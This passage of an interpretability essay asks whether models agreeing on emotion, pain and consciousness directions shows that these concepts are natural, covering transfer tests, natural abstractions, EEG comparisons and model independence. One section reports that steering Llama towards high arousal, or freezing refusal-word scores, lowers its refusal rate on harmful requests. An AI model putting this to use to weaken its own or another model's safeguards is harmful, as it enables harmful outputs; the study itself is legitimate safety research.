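For steering, pain might recover 50% and the controls an average of 61%, with a standard deviation of 12 points, which gives a $z$ of −0.9. The controls vary so much that pain's lower score could easily be chance.

The test can miss small differences. With a standard deviation of 5 points, pain would have to differ from the average control by about 10 points to stand out. The researcher could instead rank pain among the controls, which avoids assuming a normal distribution, but she would need at least 19 controls to keep the probability of pain ranking first by chance at or below 5%.

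A result of 62% would require the checks on coverage, layers and native directions before anyone could conclude that the models differ on pain. A result of 93% would require a check on vocabulary. If the pain texts had more distinctive words than the control texts, two models could match unusually well on pain just because they match on those words.

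## What does agreement between models show about the concept itself?

Suppose a fear direction transferred between many pairs of models, and did so better than matched control concepts. It would be tempting to conclude that fear marks a real division in the world, which any capable learner would discover. That conclusion takes several steps:

1. The models share a concept of fear.
2. They reached it independently.
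3. Independent learners agree on a concept because it matches a real division in the world.
4. So a new learner, trained on something else, would find the same concept.

Transfer tests and tables of distances are evidence only about whether models share the concept, and they can share it to different degrees. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that more capable models represent the relations between items more similarly, but that this trend is much weaker when the distances between items have to match closely. Shi and colleagues likewise point out that the hypothesis claims strict agreement, while the evidence for it comes from overlapping neighbours, which show only loose agreement.

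### Why independent learners might agree

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, gives one reason in *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*. He hypothesises that for most physical systems, a short summary captures everything that matters far away from the system, that people's everyday concepts are summaries of this kind, and that a wide range of minds learn roughly the same ones. For example, you can predict how a box of gas affects things outside it from its energy, volume and number of molecules, without tracking each molecule. Pain might similarly summarise many events in the nervous system well enough to predict that someone will wince, limp and ask for a doctor.

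Wentworth and David Lorell later proved a version of this in *Natural Latents* (2025). Let $X_1$ be how a person looks and sounds, and $X_2$ what they do next. Two learners predict both equally well, but each explains them with its own hidden variable, $\Lambda_A$ or $\Lambda_B$. Suppose that learner A can work out its variable from either observation alone, and that learner B's variable accounts for the whole connection between the two observations:

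$$\Lambda_A = f(X_1) = g(X_2), \qquad X_1 \perp X_2 \mid \Lambda_B$$

Once we know $\Lambda_B$, $X_1$ gives no further information about $X_2$, so $f(X_1)$ gives none about $g(X_2)$. But $f(X_1)$ and $g(X_2)$ both equal $\Lambda_A$, so $\Lambda_A$ gives no further information about itself. This is possible only if $\Lambda_B$ already determines $\Lambda_A$. If both variables meet both conditions, each determines the other, and the learners have the same concept under different names.

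For a language model, though, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are passages of text. Models that predict the same text should agree on whatever connects its parts, and that connection could come from writers' habits. For example, models trained on enough horoscopes presumably all associate Scorpios with intensity, although people born under that sign are no more intense than anyone else.

Huh and colleagues give a further reason for convergence besides the number of tasks and the size of models. Training favours simple solutions, and they expect this bias to be stronger in larger models, which would leave fewer solutions to choose from. They also prove convergence for an idealised world and for learners trained to tell whether two observations occurred close together. Up to a constant, such a learner ends up with inner products equal to

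$$K(a,b) = \log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

where $P(a,b)$ is the probability that $a$ and $b$ occur near each other. If every event has exactly one picture and one sentence, and no two events share either, a learner that sees only pictures and one that reads only sentences will get the same numbers.

Colour comes fairly close to this ideal. Huh and colleagues arranged colours by how often they occur together in photographs, and the result roughly matched both the arrangement that language models learn from text and the one that people perceive. Feelings are much further from the ideal. Someone who writes "I'm fine" may be content or miserable, and a photograph shows a face but not the feeling. Huh and colleagues accept that their proof strictly applies only to the ideal case, and that models with different information can't converge completely.

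### Are the models independent?

Language models from different companies learn from much the same websites and books. Some also learn from each other, as when Google trained its smaller Gemma 2 models to imitate a larger one. Researchers often test them on model-written stories, and Van der Ben and colleagues used two sets of these. The choice of stories or pictures can affect an emotion's position more than the choice of model does.

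Another possible explanation is that the models agree because emotional humans wrote their training text. Researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire favour this explanation in *The Shape of Stories Inside Neural Networks*. They had models rate how well each of six emotions described a story, and the ratings formed a two-dimensional space much like human judgements of valence and arousal.

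Suppose, using invented numbers, that the models would agree about fear with a probability of 0.95 if fear were a real division in the world, and 0.90 if they had only learned how people write about it. Their agreement would then raise the odds of a real division by a factor of 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. Once eleven models have agreed, a twelfth adds little evidence, because both explanations predict that it will agree too. If the two probabilities were 0.6 and 0.1 for a learner that had never read anything about feelings, finding the concept in that learner would raise the odds sixfold.

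### Emotion and the words of a refusal

Steering changes what a model does, but some of its effects may also come from associations between words, so it may not fully avoid this problem.

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, computed mean differences for 27 emotions, then looked for the two directions that best matched the valence and arousal scores the model itself gave to the emotions' names. They did this separately in Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen3 models, so the result is a replication across models. In all three, the emotions formed a rough circle, as they do in a well-known psychological model of human emotion.

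The arousal direction also affected whether the models refused harmful requests. Steering Llama towards high arousal cut its refusal rate from 86.5% to 59.5%, and steering it equally far towards low arousal raised the rate to 93.5%. Random directions had almost no effect.

Sun and colleagues propose an explanation they call lexical mediation. Llama starts 77% of its refusals with "I can't" but never starts a compliant answer that way. Compliant answers often start with "Here" or "Yes". The unembedding vectors of typical refusal words lie slightly towards low valence and low arousal, so steering towards high arousal makes those words less likely. Once the model has begun with "Here", it tends to go on to help.

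To test this, Sun and colleagues froze the scores of 21 such words at their values for the first word of the answer. Without steering, refusals fell from 86.5% to 26%, while freezing 21 random words changed nothing. Refusing clearly depends on these words, but steering may also work in other ways. With the words frozen, mild steering towards low arousal still raised refusals from 26% to 44%, though part of that rise may have occurred because the frozen scores already included some of the steering. The researchers don't claim that lexical mediation is the only mechanism.

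If they are right, a transferred emotion vector could change a second model's behaviour because both models learned which English words go with which mood. But that can't explain everything, because Berg and Kaiser's valence vector changed which of two places a model chose even though the places had meaningless names and the steering was off by the time the model answered.

### Comparing models with brains

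Even if the models were independent, their agreement might not reflect a distinction that exists in the world. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that there is no consensus on what the representations are converging to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues against inferring a single underlying reality from similar representations without a better account of what determines a representation's content. Evidence from outside language models would help here.

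In *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG*, Radwan, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared language models with EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. They had a model write 50 paraphrases of each of nine short stories, one for each of eight emotions and one neutral. They then used each story's average activations near the end of a language model to find a valence direction, as Radwan did in *Nine Emotion Centroids*.

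They repeated this in 14 models and used each direction to score written descriptions of 28 video clips. The scores from six Qwen3 models and Mistral 7B correlated with viewers' ratings of pleasantness at 0.93 or above. Four other models reached 0.65 to 0.83, and three older, smaller models (Pythia, TinyLlama and BLOOM) reached at most 0.28. Agreement between models averaged 0.995 within the Qwen3 family but only 0.585 between Qwen3 and other families. Some of the low figures may be due to the choice of layer, since valence in Gemma 4 is clearest in the first layer.

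Radwan and colleagues averaged the EEG of 123 people who watched the clips. They then fitted a ridge regression to predict each clip's score from 160 measurements (five frequency bands at each of 32 electrodes), leaving out one clip at a time. The correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.80 for Qwen3 4B, 0.87 for CLIP (a model trained on images and captions) and 0.07 for a random direction.

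These effects are large, but they come from only 28 clips, and a handful of those may account for much of the result. The correlation at the best single combination of electrode and frequency band was 0.48 across all 28 clips, but it was 0.87 for the nine chosen to evoke anger, amusement or tenderness and −0.02 for the other 19. The signal was also strongest at the back of the head, over visual areas, so it may partly reflect how angry and tender scenes look.

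A further test used 36 networks trained to recognise emotions from EEG. The more accurate networks matched the valence direction more closely, with a correlation of 0.885, but about 6.5% of random directions gave a correlation at least as high. The networks were also trained on human emotion labels, so they may not have found the direction independently.

The match with EEG may also add little to what the ratings already show. The same EEG measurements predicted viewers' ratings with a correlation of 0.86, and Qwen3 4B's scores correlated with those ratings at 0.94. If the model and the brain recordings had only pleasantness in common, we would expect them to correlate at about 0.86 × 0.94, or 0.81, which is close to the observed 0.80.

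Brains are not independent of the models either, because people wrote the models' training text. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) tests whether the factors that are supposed to make models converge, such as size, also make them more like brains. A positive answer would fit both explanations, since a better model of human writing should also be a better model of the writers. Still, the EEG result is some evidence that the models' valence direction corresponds to more than a verbal convention. Pleasant and unpleasant clips affect viewers differently, and the models may simply have learned that difference from people's writing.

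### Learners with other data

A better test of independence would use learners that share less with ordinary language models.

| Learner | What it no longer shares | What it still shares |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained on one other language | Vocabulary and most documents | Human authors, translated works |
| Model trained on text without talk of feelings | Emotion words and reports of feelings | Descriptions of what people do |
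| Model trained on silent video of people and animals | All text | People's choice of what to film |
| Model trained on animals' movements and heart rates | All text and most human behaviour | Researchers' choice of what to measure |

There is already some evidence from models of different languages. *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* (Zada, Nastase and colleagues, 2025) compared three models, each trained only on English, Chinese or French, using translations of *The Little Prince*. The researchers fitted a rotation to align the models on half of the sentences and tested it on the rest. The average correlation was only 0.115 above that of untrained models, with a peak of 0.154 in the later middle layers. This may understate the similarity, because each rotation was fitted on just 825 sentences. They also learned to predict listeners' brain activity from the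 model of their language, and these predictions carried over to people who heard the story in another language. So the models share something that doesn't depend on vocabulary, but the study didn't test emotions separately.

No one seems to have trained a model on text without talk of feelings to look for a fear direction. A researcher would have to remove whole passages in which people report or discuss feelings, not just the names of emotions, because Hollowell could identify an emotion from the other words in a story. She would have to keep passages in which people run, hide or freeze, and she would need a comparison model trained with as much text removed on some other subject. If a fear direction from an ordinary model still worked in the filtered model, that would suggest that fear can be learned from what people do. If it failed while the control concepts transferred well, the shared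 concept would depend more on how people talk.

A model trained on video or on animals' movements would be even more independent. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) extends the study of convergence to models that learn how a situation changes in response to actions. Such a model might need to represent something like fear to predict that an animal will avoid the place where a predator attacked it, but it would have much less need to represent guilt or embarrassment.

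### Why consciousness is the hardest case

People use "conscious" for being awake, for being aware of oneself, and for having any experience at all. They also disagree about which animals and machines are conscious. Models trained on their writing will learn these uses and disagreements, so two models could agree closely about consciousness because they learned the same habits of speech. The vector that makes models claim to be conscious may reflect little more than those habits.

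The horoscope problem is worse for mental-state concepts. One commenter on Wentworth's post points out that an unnatural concept becomes useful for predicting the world if influential enough people use it. To predict what people write, a model has to represent what they call conscious, even if the word doesn't pick out any single thing.

Philosophers call a related difficulty the disjunction problem. If an internal state responds to two things that always occur together, it's unclear which one it represents. In text, experiences nearly always come with descriptions of experience. A direction that is active in both models when someone describes a sunset could represent the experience, the description, or being the kind of creature that people describe this way. Transferring the direction between models wouldn't show which of these it represents, because all three would transfer.

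Other kinds of data may not solve this. A model trained on behaviour would learn whatever helps predict behaviour. If a being could act exactly as people do without experiencing anything, the model would represent it the same way it represents a person. Huh and colleagues raise a similar concern when they ask whether language can convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse. If it can't, language models could agree perfectly and all lack the same information.

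A shared concept of experience also wouldn't show that either model has experiences. Two models that can't fly can still share a representation of flight that is good enough to explain how birds stay in the air.

### Shared usage may still track something real

People may use a word consistently because it refers to something real. Wentworth argues that we can learn a word from a few examples only if it has few possible meanings. There are $2^{1000}$ ways to sort 1,000 situations into painful and not painful. Each labelled example rules out at most half of the remaining ways, so a child with no other guidance would need all 1,000 labels. If ten examples are enough, the child must have been choosing among at most $2^{10}$, or 1,024, of those ways. Wentworth thinks the choices are so few because the world has few natural divisions.

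People who disagree about consciousness could still be talking about the same thing and be wrong about its nature, just as people talked about trees long before anyone saw wood cells under a microscope. The discovery of those cells taught them something about trees without changing what the word "tree" referred to.

But the candidates might also be few because people are alike. The commenter who made the point about influential people also expects "tree" to depend mostly on trees, but "justice" to depend on human social instincts and how we happened to evolve. Another commenter describes traditional Polynesian navigators, who track their progress by picturing a reference island that may not exist. Western anthropologists, who were used to navigating with maps, took the island for an emergency refuge. Wentworth accepts that minds with different needs use different concepts, just as people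 on a tropical island may have no concept of snow. So even if a concept is natural, a new learner might never form it.

The reply is stronger for pain than for consciousness. Injuries, painkillers and the behaviour of other animals give evidence about pain that doesn't depend on how people use the word, although none of it is conclusive. Researchers usually decide whether someone had a conscious experience by asking them, so even the evidence from outside language models depends heavily on what people say.
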